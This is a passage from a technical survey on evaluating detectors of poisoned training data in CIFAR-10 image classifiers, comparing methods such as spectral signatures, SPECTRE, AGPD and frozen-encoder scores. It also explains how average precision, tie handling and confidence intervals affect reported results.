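The reported recall and false positive rates imply that spectral signatures flagged about 1,420 images in each of several tests, so its recall could not have exceeded about 28%. Against the Blended attack, about 1,400 of those images were poisoned, a precision of 98%, so the low recall came entirely from the cutoff and not from the ranking above it. Against LF, an attack with a low-frequency trigger, only about two of the flagged images were poisoned. When half of a class is poisoned, either half can look like the outliers. Spectral signatures still did poorly when the poison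 was spread over five classes, flagging about 15% of the dataset and catching about 20% of the poison.

SPECTRE addresses a related weakness in spectral signatures, which compute the average and spread of each class from data that includes the poison. The poison therefore distorts the baseline used to detect it. According to Dey and Islam, SPECTRE uses robust estimates, which a minority of bad samples should affect less, and a different outlier score called quantum entropy.

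SPECTRE fits these estimates separately for each class, so its scores are not comparable between classes. Dey and Islam discovered this by accident when they merged all its scores into one list for an attack that relabelled dogs as cats, and removed the top 2,728 images. One class held 1,499 of the 1,500 poisoned samples, but 2,372 of the removed images came from other classes, and recall was 23%. Removing the same number from inside that class would have caught 80.5% of the poisoned samples. A defender doesn't know which class that is, so Dey and Islam then removed an equal share from every class.

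### Gradients instead of activations

Yuan and colleagues' own detector, AGPD, addresses the problem that a backdoored model may give poisoned and clean images of the target class very similar activations. Because the images themselves are very different, the model must move them toward those similar activations from different directions. AGPD tries to capture the direction with a gradient. For each image, it computes how the logit of the assigned label would change if the activations in a layer changed, averaged over positions in the image.

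The method needs at least one trusted clean image per class as a reference. It measures the angle between each image's gradient and the reference's, and finds the image with the largest angle. Each image then gets a closeness score:

$$s(x) = \frac{1-\cos\theta_{\text{far}}(x)}{\big(1-\cos\theta_{\text{far}}(x)\big) + \big(1-\cos\theta_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)}$$

where $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ is the angle to the clean reference and $\theta_{\text{far}}$ the angle to the farthest image. A score of 1 means that the gradient points the same way as the reference, and 0 means that it points the same way as the farthest image, so low scores are suspicious.

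AGPD first looks for classes whose gradients are unusually spread out, rather than ranking the whole dataset at once. It then repeatedly removes images with a closeness below 0.05 from those classes, recomputing the angles each time. In the same twelve tests, with ten clean images per class, its average recall was 96.7% at a false positive rate of 0.17%.

The step that identifies the target class is a weak point. Yuan and colleagues attacked AGPD, their own method, by blending a faint trigger into images that already belonged to the target class. At one trigger strength, the attack succeeded 51% of the time, but the class did not look unusual enough for AGPD to identify it, so AGPD caught no poisoned images. Comparing each image with the 200 farthest images instead of one raised recall to 99.5%, but with a false positive rate of 11%.

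They also added up to 1,000 ordinary mislabelled images to the target class. Recall stayed high, and the false positive rate rose to 1.8%, or about 800 images, most of which were probably the mislabelled ones. AGPD seems to find images that do not belong with their label, whether or not an attacker put them there.

### Scoring the label directly

A detector can ignore the trigger and test whether each label fits its image. This is the natural approach to FLIP, an attack that changes labels but not images. Dey and Islam used it on CIFAR-10 with 1,500 of the 50,000 labels flipped and four pairs of classes: truck to deer, dog to cat, car to truck and cat to dog. Not every flip follows the named pair. In the truck-to-deer attack, only 1,209 of the 1,500 new labels were "deer".

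Their neighbour score is the share of an image's nearest neighbours that have a different label:

$$d(x) = \frac{m(x)}{k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of neighbours examined and $m(x)$ is the number of them whose label differs from that of image $x$. The neighbours are the images with the most similar features, and the labels are those in the dataset, right or wrong. Dey and Islam use 20 neighbours. If a picture of a dog has the label "cat" and 17 of its 20 neighbours have other labels, it scores 0.85. The idea comes from Deep k-NN, an earlier defence that uses a vote among the neighbours to decide whether to keep a sample. Using the share of differing labels instead of the vote gives a ranking, though with many ties.

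The prototype score compares an image with the average of each class:

$$p(x) = \max_{c}\,\cos\big(f(x), \bar f_c\big) - \cos\big(f(x), \bar f_{\text{own}}\big)$$

where $f(x)$ is the image's feature vector, $\bar f_c$ the average feature vector of the images labelled $c$, and $\bar f_{\text{own}}$ the average for the label that the image itself carries. The score is zero if the image's own class fits best and positive if another class fits better. The flipped images also enter the averages, so Dey and Islam tried a trimmed version that drops the 20% of each class farthest from its average and computes the average again.

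Both scores rely on most labels near an image being right and on the features placing similar objects together. They work less well when classes are similar. Before running any attack, Dey and Islam counted the images that would still pass, with a score of 0.5 or less, if someone relabelled them. They found 265 dogs that would pass as cats, but no trucks that would pass as deer.

A model's loss on a sample takes less extra computation, since training already produces it. For a sample with label $\tilde y$, the loss is usually $-\log P(\tilde y \mid x)$, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that label. Whether a low or high loss is suspicious depends on the attack, so a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell which end of the list to delete. Yuan and colleagues found that ABL, which flags samples whose loss drops early, caught 90% of BadNets poison but under 1%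 of Input-Aware poison, which models take longer to learn. FLIP's images contain no trigger that would make the wrong labels easy to learn, so Dey and Islam treat a high loss as suspicious.

Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, looks for labels that conflict with a classifier's predicted probabilities. Dey and Islam used it with cross-validated probabilities, so each sample's prediction came from a classifier that had not trained on that sample. This matters because a model can eventually fit wrong labels that it sees in training.

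### The same score in different feature spaces

The neighbour and prototype scores are computed from features. Most earlier defences take these features from a model trained on the suspect data, which learns them by fitting the labels that the defender wants to check. Dey and Islam measured how much this matters by changing only the features and keeping the labels and scoring methods fixed.

They compared three sources. The first was a ResNet-32, a small image classifier, trained on the poisoned labels. The second was DINOv2, a public image encoder that learned from images without labels, which they used without further training. The third was a control, a ResNet-32 trained on the correct labels. No real defender could use this control, because anyone who had the correct labels would not need to look for poisoned ones.

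They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample scores above a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the dog-to-cat attack, the neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.546 on the poisoned model's features, 0.967 on the DINOv2 features and 0.995 on the features from correct labels. The prototype score on the poisoned model's features did no better, at 0.511.

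The area under the precision-recall curve shows the same pattern for two attacks. A random ranking would score about 0.03 here.

| Source of features | Neighbour score, truck to deer | Neighbour score, dog to cat | Trimmed prototype score, truck to deer | Trimmed prototype score, dog to cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, poisoned labels | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| DINOv2, small | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
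| DINOv2, larger | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-32, correct labels | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training the small classifier on a dog labelled "cat" moves the dog's features close to those of cats. Its neighbours then have the label "cat" too, so the score shows no conflict. DINOv2 was not trained on these labels, so its features keep the dog among other dogs. In the control, the same small classifier gives nearly perfect rankings when it trains on correct labels, so the damage comes from fitting the poison rather than from a general weakness in the classifier's features.

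Ranking by the poisoned model's loss separated poisoned samples from clean ones somewhat better than ranking by its features, with an AUROC of 0.757 for dog to cat and 0.893 for truck to deer. Confident Learning on the DINOv2 features reached 0.959 for dog to cat, close to the trimmed prototype score's 0.951.

Frozen features don't help a method that ignores labels and searches for structure inside a class. Within the target class of the dog-to-cat attack, activation clustering had an AUROC of 0.903 on the poisoned model's features and 0.122 on DINOv2's, far worse than chance. Dey and Islam say that the poisoned model creates the structure because it has learned the trigger. This explanation is incomplete, since FLIP's training images contain no trigger, and fitting the wrong labels may itself separate the flipped images from the rest of the class. Whatever the cause, a defender has to choose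 the features and the score together. Clean-label poison would probably defeat the neighbour score on frozen features, because its labels fit the images.

Using a frozen encoder also takes little compute. Running the small DINOv2 over the 50,000 images took about 8% as long as training the classifier once, and the defender can reuse the features for any set of labels. With SPECTRE, the defender has to train a model on the poisoned data before scoring anything, so scoring and retraining together take about two full training runs, compared with 1.08 for the frozen encoder.

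The experiment covers one dataset, one classifier architecture, one poisoning rate and one trigger that worked properly. CIFAR-10 also favours DINOv2, because the encoder learned from web images that look much like CIFAR-10's. A simple nearest-neighbour classifier on its features gets 96.3% of CIFAR-10 right. Dey and Islam call this the first limitation they would raise. The encoder might not group similar objects at all on medical scans or satellite images, which they did not test.

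## How are the precision-recall curve and average precision computed?

Each of these scores puts the training set in order. An experimenter who knows which samples are poisoned can measure how good that order is by trying every possible cut:

1. Sort the samples by suspicion score, highest first.
2. Flag only the top sample, and compute precision and recall.
3. Flag the top two samples, then the top three, and so on down the list, computing both figures each time.
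4. Plot each pair as a point, with recall on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical axis.

These points make up the precision-recall curve. Average precision (AP) adds up the precision values, weighting each by how much recall rose at that cut:

$$\text{AP} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k$$

Here $P_k$ and $R_k$ are the precision and recall with the top $k$ of $N$ samples flagged, and $R_0$ is zero. If $n$ samples are poisoned, recall rises by $1/n$ each time the cut passes one of them and stays the same otherwise. The terms for clean samples are therefore zero, and AP is the ordinary mean of the precision values at the ranks of the poisoned samples. If the $i$-th poisoned sample from the top has rank $k_i$, precision there is $i/k_i$, so

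$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{i}{k_i}$$

### Ten samples by hand

Suppose a dataset has ten samples, and the three poisoned ones rank first, third and sixth.

| Samples flagged | Sample just added | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | poisoned | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/3 |
| 2 | clean | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/3 |
| 3 | poisoned | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/3 |
| 4 | clean | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/3 |
| 5 | clean | 2/5 = 0.40 | 2/3 |
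| 6 | poisoned | 3/6 = 0.50 | 3/3 |
| 7 | clean | 3/7 = 0.43 | 3/3 |
| 8 | clean | 3/8 = 0.38 | 3/3 |
| 9 | clean | 3/9 = 0.33 | 3/3 |
| 10 | clean | 3/10 = 0.30 | 3/3 |

AP is (1 + 2/3 + 1/2) / 3, or about 0.72.

Mistakes at the top of the list lower AP the most. If the poisoned sample at rank 1 swaps with the clean one at rank 2, the poisoned samples rank second, third and sixth, and AP falls to 0.56. If the poisoned sample at rank 6 swaps with the clean one at rank 7 instead, AP falls only to 0.70. Moving that sample to the bottom of the list would lower AP only to 0.66. In general, when the $i$-th poisoned sample, at rank $k$, swaps with a clean sample directly below it, AP falls by $i / (n\,k(k+1))$.

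A ranking with a higher AP can be less useful to a defender. For example, two rankings might order the same 5,000 images, 500 of which are poisoned. Ranking A puts ten clean images first and then all 500 poisoned ones, which gives an AP of 0.92. Ranking B puts 490 poisoned images first and the other ten at the bottom, which gives an AP of 0.98. Deleting the top 510 images removes all the poison with ranking A but leaves ten poisoned images with ranking B.

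### Joining the points

The curve is jagged because clean and poisoned samples move it in different directions. When the cut passes a clean sample, precision falls and recall stays the same, so the curve drops straight down. When it passes a poisoned sample, recall rises, and so does precision unless it is already 1. In the ten-sample example, precision is 0.67, 0.50 and 0.40 at the same recall of 2/3, and AP uses only the 0.67.

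Joining the points of a precision-recall curve with straight lines gives the wrong area when the points are far apart, as Davis and Goadrich (2006) showed in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*. In their example, a dataset has 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. One cut flags 5 positives and 5 negatives, and the next flags 10 positives and 30 negatives. The second cut adds 5 positives and 25 negatives, so a cut between the two should add five negatives for every positive.

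| Positives flagged | Negatives flagged | Correct precision | Precision on a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.375 | 0.450 |
| 7 | 15 | 0.318 | 0.400 |
| 8 | 20 | 0.286 | 0.350 |
| 9 | 25 | 0.265 | 0.300 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The straight line is too high here because precision falls quickly at first and then levels off. The line is too low where precision rises between two cuts, but precision usually falls as the cut moves down a ranked list.

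Connecting the points with straight lines can greatly overstate the area under the curve. Davis and Goadrich also give an example with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, in which the only known point between the ends of the curve has a recall of 0.02 and a precision of 1. The area is 0.50 with straight lines and 0.031 with the correct interpolation.

When the cut moves one sample at a time and no scores tie, neighbouring points are very close together. The method then matters little in a large dataset, but it still matters in a small one. These are the areas for the ten-sample example:

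| Method | Area |
|---|---|
| Step-wise AP | 0.722 |
| Straight lines through every point | 0.678 |
| Straight lines through the highest point at each recall | 0.806 |
| Davis and Goadrich's interpolation through every point | 0.683 |
| Interpolated AP at eleven recall levels | 0.727 |

Interpolated AP, a convention from information retrieval, replaces the precision at each recall level with the highest precision at that recall or any higher one. The eleven-level version averages these interpolated precisions at recalls of 0, 0.1, ..., 1. Averaging them at the three poisoned samples instead would give 0.722 here, the same as ordinary AP, because precision already falls from each poisoned sample to the next. If the poisoned samples were at ranks 2, 3 and 6, averaging at the poisoned samples would give an interpolated AP of 0.61, compared with an ordinary AP of 0.56.

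In *Area under the Precision-Recall Curve*, Boyd, Eng and Page (2013) compared eight estimators on simulated scores, for which they could calculate the true area. They recommend AP, joining every point with straight lines, or applying Davis and Goadrich's interpolation to the median precision at each recall. An estimator that used only the best cuts still overestimated the area with 1,000 positives among 10,000 samples. They suspect that choosing the cuts that happen to do best on the test data is much like training on it.

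### One dataset, six areas

*Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2024) compared ten tools on the same predictions. These came from a simple classifier that labelled one cluster of blood cells as a particular type of immune cell and all the other cells as something else. The tools returned six different areas under the precision-recall curve, ranging from 0.416 to 0.684.

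When a classifier only answers yes or no, its average precision (AP) depends heavily on how the software connects the points on the curve, because there are only two score levels. If the detector that flags 450 of 500 poisoned images and 150 of 4,500 clean ones gives flagged images a score of 1 and the rest 0, the only cuts are at 600 and 5,000 images. Step-wise AP is then 0.69. Straight lines that start from a precision of 1 at zero recall give 0.83, although neither cut has a precision above 0.75.

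The software used to compute the precision-recall curve and its area can also change which method ranks first. In a contest to predict a complication of pregnancy, one of the 13 teams ranked first in three of the calculations, tenth in four and last in seven. Chen, Miao and colleagues found that some tools join distant points with straight lines, some leave out part of the recall range, and some always start the curve at a precision of 1, even when the top-ranked sample is a false positive. Most of the tools gave the same AUROC.

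The same metric name can refer to different calculations. The documentation for *average_precision_score*, a function in the Python library scikit-learn, distinguishes AP from the area under straight lines drawn between the curve's points, which it describes as potentially too optimistic. Lightning AI's *Average Precision* page gives the same formula for AP but describes the result as equivalent to the area under the curve. The scikit-learn function used straight lines before version 0.19, so its results from before and after that change may not be comparable. Chen, Miao and colleagues advise researchers to name the tool, its version and its method, and to report results from more than one method where they can.

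### Tied scores

Scores don't determine the order of tied samples, so the software or the experimenter has to. With 20 neighbours, Dey and Islam's neighbour score can take only 21 values. Of the 50,000 training images, 396 tie at the maximum score in the truck-to-deer attack and 156 in the dog-to-cat attack. Dey and Islam leave tied images in dataset order, so in the truck-to-deer attack, an image's position in the dataset determines whether it ranks 1st or 396th. A defender who could delete only 200 images would choose them from the 396 by dataset position.

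Their prototype score has even larger ties, with about 92% of the images at exactly zero. These ties matter much less because they are among the least suspicious images, which a sensible removal budget would never include.

Ties can change AP a lot. Suppose the top three samples in the ten-sample example have the same score. Two of them are poisoned, and the third poisoned sample is still at rank 6.

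| How the tie is handled | AP |
|---|---|
| Both poisoned samples first | 0.83 |
| Clean sample first | 0.56 |
| Average over all orders | 0.70 |
| All three samples enter at one cut | 0.61 |

When all three tied samples enter together, both poisoned samples get a precision of 2/3. The scikit-learn function adds tied samples together in this way, so its result does not depend on the order of the data. *When, Not How Much* (Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) also uses this rule when ranking future time periods by how likely an event is. The rule usually gives a lower AP than averaging over the possible orders. For one positive tied with one negative, it gives an AP of 1/2, while the average over the two orders is 3/4.

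Keeping tied samples in dataset order is the most dangerous option. A detector that gives every image the same score cannot distinguish poisoned images from clean ones. But if the dataset lists its 500 poisoned images before its 4,500 clean ones, the detector gets an AP of 1. If the poisoned images come last, its AP is 0.05. *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol* (2026) gives a similar example from recommender systems, where one relevant item ties with 30 irrelevant ones. If the relevant item comes first in the data, it is always in the top ten, but random tie-breaking would put it there only 32% of the time. Chen, Miao and colleagues found that PerfMeas, one of the ten tools they examined, orders tied samples by their position in the input.

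Shuffling the data before sorting removes this bias, although the result still depends on the shuffle. In a worked example in *DSCH-Loss* (2026), AP is 0.710 for one order and 0.691 on average. An experimenter can also calculate the average directly, without trying every order, as *Hashing as Tie-Aware Learning to Rank* (2017) explains. Suppose $t$ tied samples start at rank $b$, $v$ of them are poisoned, and $u$ poisoned samples rank above the tie. In a random order, the position $j$ places below the start of the tie adds on average

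$$\frac{v}{t}\cdot\frac{u + 1 + j\,\frac{v-1}{t-1}}{b+j}$$

to the sum of precision values. The fraction $v/t$ is the chance that this position holds a poisoned sample. If it does, the numerator of the other fraction is the expected number of poisoned samples down to that point. For the three-way tie, the positions add 0.67, 0.50 and 0.44. Adding 0.50 for the poisoned sample at rank 6 and dividing by three gives 0.70, as in the table.

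*Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025) recommends reporting the range between the best and worst orders of tied items as well as the average. This would be useful for the neighbour score, because if half of the 396 tied images in the truck-to-deer attack were poisoned, their order alone could change AP by up to 0.09.

### How much can chance change the result?

AP is unstable when there are few poisoned samples. One swap at the top of the ten-sample list changed it by 0.17, but with 500 poisoned samples the same swap would change it by only 0.001. The size of the whole dataset matters much less. An AP from Gao and colleagues' Narcissus test, for example, would average only 25 precision values.

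Boyd and colleagues recommend two simple confidence intervals. One treats AP as if it were a proportion measured on the $n$ positive samples:

$$\text{AP} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\text{AP}(1-\text{AP})}{n}}$$

This can extend above 1 or below 0. The other, the logit interval, makes the same calculation for $\log(\text{AP}/(1-\text{AP}))$, with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n\,\text{AP}(1-\text{AP})}$, and converts the ends back. For an AP of 0.90 it gives:

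| Poisoned samples | 95% logit interval |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.71 to 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.82 to 0.95 |
| 500 | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| 5,000 | 0.89 to 0.91 |

For the ten-sample example, with an AP of 0.72 and three poisoned samples, the interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97.

Researchers more often use a bootstrap. They draw from the scored samples with replacement to make a new dataset of the same size, compute its AP, and repeat this about a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Boyd and colleagues advise drawing the positive and negative samples separately, so that the proportion of positives stays the same.

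A 95% interval should contain the true value in at least 95% of datasets. In Boyd and colleagues' simulations, intervals from the two formulas met this standard, but bootstrap intervals did not when there were few positives. A resample repeats some samples and omits others, so it has less information than the original data, and 20 positives may be too few to represent the possible scores. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) found that intervals from a corrected bootstrap, called BCa, contained the true AP or AUROC more often than ordinary bootstrap intervals did at all nine sample sizes tested.

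Two detectors that score the same images need a paired comparison, because images that are hard for one are often hard for the other. The experimenter computes both APs on each resample and records the difference. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of samples. A paired comparison can reveal a real difference even when the detectors' separate intervals overlap.

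Dey and Islam did this with a thousand resamples and the trimmed prototype score. On the truck-to-deer attack, replacing the poisoned model's features with those of the small DINOv2 encoder raised the area under the curve by 0.710 (interval 0.688 to 0.730). Using the larger encoder added another 0.018 (interval 0.013 to 0.022), so it is very likely better on this attack, though only slightly.

These intervals are a poor guide to the next attack, because resampling the images from one attack cannot show how much results vary between attacks. The trimmed prototype score on the small encoder's features had an area of 0.976 for truck to deer, 0.789 for car to truck, 0.786 for cat to dog and 0.727 for dog to cat. These attacks had the same type, size and dataset, but their areas differed by up to 0.25, about ten times the distance from Dey and Islam's 0.710 gain to either end of its interval.

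The bootstrap can't measure variation between training runs, because it resamples finished scores. Dey and Islam's frozen features give the same ranking every time for a given set of labels. But spectral signatures and AGPD rely on a model trained on the suspect data, and retraining it with a different random seed could change the ranking. Schoess and von Wangenheim acknowledge the same limit in their bootstrap intervals. On four of their five datasets, they also repeat the experiment on five data splits and count how often each difference keeps its sign.

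A researcher testing a poison detector would similarly have to plant the poison, retrain any model the detector uses and score the samples again for each run. Several runs of one attack show how much the result depends on the seed and on which images the attacker chose, but only tests on other attacks show whether the detector works more widely. With just three or four attacks, listing every AP is better than reporting only the average, because an average of 0.82 for the trimmed prototype score would hide its AP of 0.727 on the dog-to-cat attack.

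## What does an average precision of 0.93 mean?

Mu and colleagues report that AP rose from 0.25 to 0.93 as their repair loop progressed. Whether 0.93 is good depends on which class is positive and how common it is. With 10% poison, 0.93 is excellent if the poisoned images are the positives, but only slightly better than a random order if the clean images are. With 1% poison and clean images as the positives, even the worst possible ranking has an AP above 0.93.

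### Chance and the worst case

In a random ranking, the share of positives above any cutoff is on average the same as in the whole dataset, so the expected average precision is close to that share. If 10% of the images are poisoned, a random ranking scores about 0.10 when the poisoned images are the positives and about 0.90 when the clean images are.

In a small dataset chance is higher, because a positive that happens to land at rank 1 gets a precision of 1. The exact value comes from treating the whole dataset as one big tie. For $N$ samples, $n$ of them positive, the expected AP is

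$$\frac{n-1}{N-1} + \frac{N-n}{N-1}\cdot\frac{H_N}{N}, \qquad H_N = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1N$$

This gives 0.101 for 500 positives in 5,000 samples, but 0.45 for three positives in ten. The ten-sample ranking with an AP of 0.72 is therefore less impressive than it looks.

The lowest possible AP is above zero, because a dataset has a limited number of negatives and this limits how far precision can fall (Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues, 2012, *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*). In their example, a dataset has 100 positives and 200 negatives. A precision of 20% at a recall of 60% is impossible there, because it would take 60 true positives and 240 false positives, 40 more than the 200 negatives available.

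The worst ranking puts every negative first. Let $p$ be the share of positives. Once the cut has passed all the negatives and a fraction $r$ of the positives, the flagged samples make up $1-p+pr$ of the dataset, and the positives among them make up $pr$. Dividing the second by the first gives the precision at recall $r$, and averaging over all recalls gives the minimum area:

$$\int_0^1 \frac{pr}{1-p+pr}\,dr = \int_0^1 \left(1 - \frac{1-p}{1-p+pr}\right)dr = 1 + \frac{(1-p)\ln(1-p)}{p}$$

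For AP itself, with $n$ positives and $m$ negatives, the minimum is the mean of $i/(i+m)$ for $i$ from 1 to $n$. The two are almost equal unless there are very few positives.

| Positive class | Share of positives | AP of a random ranking | Lowest possible AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, 1% poison | 1% | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Poisoned, 10% poison | 10% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Either, 50% poison | 50% | 0.50 | 0.31 |
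| Clean, 10% poison | 90% | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Clean, 1% poison | 99% | 0.99 | 0.95 |

A weak detector can easily reach an AP of 0.93 when clean images are the positives. Suppose it places 675 of the 4,500 clean images in the running example at the clean end of the list and orders the other 4,325 images, including all 500 poisoned ones, at random. Its AP is about 0.93 for clean images, but only about 0.12 when the list is read from the other end with poisoned images as the positives. A defender who deleted the 500 most suspicious images would remove about 58 poisoned ones.

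### Which images did Mu and colleagues count?

Mu and colleagues' starting AP of 0.25 is too low to be the AP for clean images in a pool that is 90% clean, as their stated poisoning rate implies. Boyd and colleagues' formula gives a minimum of about 0.74 for such a pool, however bad the detector. Mu and colleagues don't discuss this discrepancy. They rank clean images first and describe the task as identifying them, so a reader would naturally take clean images to be the positives.

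The simplest explanation is that the paper counted poisoned images as the positives and reversed the ranking, so that the images judged most likely to be poisoned came first. An AP of 0.25 would then be somewhat better than chance and 0.93 would be very good, which fits a method whose repaired model starts out poor and improves. The paper can't have counted poisoned images as positives with the clean ones first, because a better ranking would then have lowered AP towards 0.05.

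Clean images could still be the positives if they made up less than about 42% of the pool. If half the pool were clean, the lowest possible AP would be 0.31. A clean share below 42% seems unlikely, since Mu and colleagues describe ranking all the training images. Alternatively, they might have calculated AP differently, for example by measuring the area over only part of the recall range.

The end of a plotted precision-recall curve can show which class is positive. A cut at the bottom of the list flags every sample, so precision there equals the share of positives. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) includes this endpoint in its definition of a precision-recall curve. With 10% poison, a curve that runs to the final cut ends at a precision of 0.1 if the poisoned images are the positives and 0.9 if the clean ones are.

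This makes Mu and colleagues' values hard to compare with anyone else's, though not necessarily wrong. Suppose a detector put half of the clean images at the clean end and ordered all the other images at random. Its AP for clean images would be 0.97, which seems better than 0.93, but its AP for poisoned images would be only about 0.18.

The later paper by Niu and colleagues repeats much of the wording and does not name the positive class either. They write that AP improves over the iterations but give no values in the text.

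### The class should match the job

A defender who plans to delete images should count the poisoned ones as positives, and one who is choosing a trusted subset should count the clean ones. The subset can leave out most of the clean images because, according to Zeng and colleagues, less than 1% of the dataset can be enough for some defences.

Even with the right positive class, AP is a poor measure of a trusted subset, because it averages over every clean image in the dataset. Suppose a ranking of 50,000 images puts 100 poisoned images first, then all 45,000 clean ones, then the other 4,900 poisoned ones. Its AP for clean images is 0.986, but a defender who takes the top 1,000 gets 100 poisoned images. Eight poisoned images were enough to ruin the repair method that Zeng and colleagues tested. Precision within the subset the defender will use is more informative.

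That precision also needs a chance level for comparison. Zeng and colleagues used several detectors to pick 100 supposedly clean images from each CIFAR-10 class, then measured how many of those from the attacked class were clean. One detector, MI-DCM, reconstructs a typical image of each class from a trained model and selects images close to that image.

| Attack | Precision of random picks | Precision of MI-DCM |
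|---|---|---|
| Targeted label-flipping | 83.3% | 93.3% |
| BadNets | 66.7% | 62.0% |
| Poison Frogs (clean-label) | 90% | 72.7% |
| Narcissus (clean-label) | 90% | 0.0% |

MI-DCM's precision was higher against Poison Frogs than against BadNets, but much further below chance. Against Narcissus, every sample it picked in the attacked class was poisoned, so it would have done far better with its ranking reversed. Zeng and colleagues normalise precision by the poisoning rate to compare attacks.

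### The same detector at different poisoning rates

Suppose a detector flags 95% of poisoned images and 5% of clean ones, and gives all flagged images one score and all the others a lower one. If tied images are counted together, its AP for poisoned images is 0.95 times the fraction of flagged images that are poisoned, plus 0.05 times the fraction of all images that are poisoned.

| Poisoning rate | AP, poisoned images positive | AP, clean images positive |
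|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.989 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.999 |
| 0.1% | 0.018 | 0.9999 |

The detector is equally good at separating the two groups in every row. Rarer poison lowers one AP and raises the other, so comparing APs from tests at different poison rates can rank the worse detector higher. A second detector with the same recall but a false positive rate of 1% would have an AP of 0.47 at 1% poison, below the first detector's 0.65 at 10% poison, even though it wrongly flags a fifth as many clean images.

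The effect is just as large on real data. Boyd and colleagues trained a model to predict which professor advises which student. The area under its precision-recall curve was 0.851 on a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, and 0.330 on the original test set, which had 24 negatives for every positive. They propose a normalised area, which subtracts the minimum possible area and divides by the remaining range, so that the worst ranking scores 0 and the best scores 1. Normalising barely narrowed the gap between the two test sets, giving areas of 0.785 and 0.316.

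If recall and the false positive rate at every cut stay the same when the share of positives changes, a researcher can use the precision-recall curve at one share to calculate the curve at another. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, did this for a simple classifier. He measured its curve on 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives, then predicted the curve for 500 positives and 5,000 negatives. The prediction agreed well with the measured curve.

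Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, use the same idea to put all results on a common scale. They choose a reference share of positives, $\pi_0$, and reweight the false positives to match it:

$$\text{calibrated precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + \frac{\pi(1-\pi_0)}{\pi_0(1-\pi)}FP}$$

Here $\pi$ is the actual share. Converting a test with 10% poison to a reference of 1% means counting each false positive eleven times. On a set of credit card transactions, the formula gave nearly the same area as repeatedly discarding random samples until the data had the reference share. Siblini and colleagues advise choosing a reference close to the real share. On four highly imbalanced datasets, the model ranking with a reference of 50% was closer to the ranking by AUROC than to the ranking by the original area.

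These conversions are unreliable for poison detectors that train a model on the suspect data, because changing the amount of poison also changes the scores. In Niu and colleagues' tests with BadNets, SPECTRE's recall fell from 98% with 500 poisoned images to 85% with 5,000, while the cosine score's recall rose from 91% to 99%. Reweighting the false positives from a test at 10% poison would miss such changes, so measuring how one of these detectors performs at 0.1% requires a test with 0.1% poison.

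### Precision-recall-gain curves

Flach and Kull (2015), in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, argue that nobody should average precision values in the first place. They consider it inconsistent to use a harmonic mean for F1 but an ordinary mean for the area under the curve. They rescale both axes, with $p$ as the share of positives:

$$\text{precision gain} = \frac{\text{precision} - p}{(1-p)\,\text{precision}}, \qquad \text{recall gain} = \frac{\text{recall} - p}{(1-p)\,\text{recall}}$$

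A detector that flags everything has a precision gain of 0 and a recall gain of 1 at any poisoning rate, so the baseline is always in the same place. Straight lines between points are valid on these axes, and the area under the curve is directly related to an expected F1 score.

The choice of area often affects which model looks best. Flach and Kull compared 30 models on each of 886 classification tasks. In 24% of the tasks, the model with the largest ordinary area was not the one with the largest gain area.

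Williams shows that precision gain equals $1 - F/R$, where $F$ is the false positive rate and $R$ is the recall, so it does not depend on the poisoning rate. The detector with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate has a precision gain of 0.947 in every row of the last table. But recall gain and the area under the precision-recall-gain curve still depend on the poisoning rate.

When poison is rare, the new scale also gives very little weight to high recall. At 1% poison, the recall gain is already 0.91 at 10% recall and 0.99 at 50% recall. The second half of the poison therefore takes up only 1% of the horizontal axis, although that half matters most to a defender worried about leftover poison. Siblini and colleagues call the gain area "hardly usable" under extreme imbalance, because most values are close to 1.

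Gain curves are also unsuitable for choosing a trusted subset. With 10% poison and clean images as the positives, recall gain is negative until the cut includes 90% of the clean images. Flach and Kull leave negative gains off the plot, so the area excludes the top of the list, where the defender would choose the subset. The same omission reversed the order of two models in one of their comparisons. AdaBoost had a lower ordinary area than logistic regression (0.724 against 0.773) but a higher gain area (0.714 against 0.687), because its worst mistakes came early in the ranking, where recall gain is negative.

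Another practical drawback is that Flach and Kull's original code went unmaintained for many years and has long-known problems, according to *meval* (2025). That paper presents a toolbox for analysing model performance, which includes a new version of the code.

### What a paper should state

To interpret an AP, a reader needs to know the positive class, which end of the list comes first, and how many positives and negatives the detector ranked. These counts can differ from those for the whole training set. For a clean-label attack that poisons 1% of CIFAR-10, chance AP is 0.01 if the detector ranks the whole training set, but 0.10 if it ranks only the target class. A paper should also report which software computed the AP and how it handles ties.

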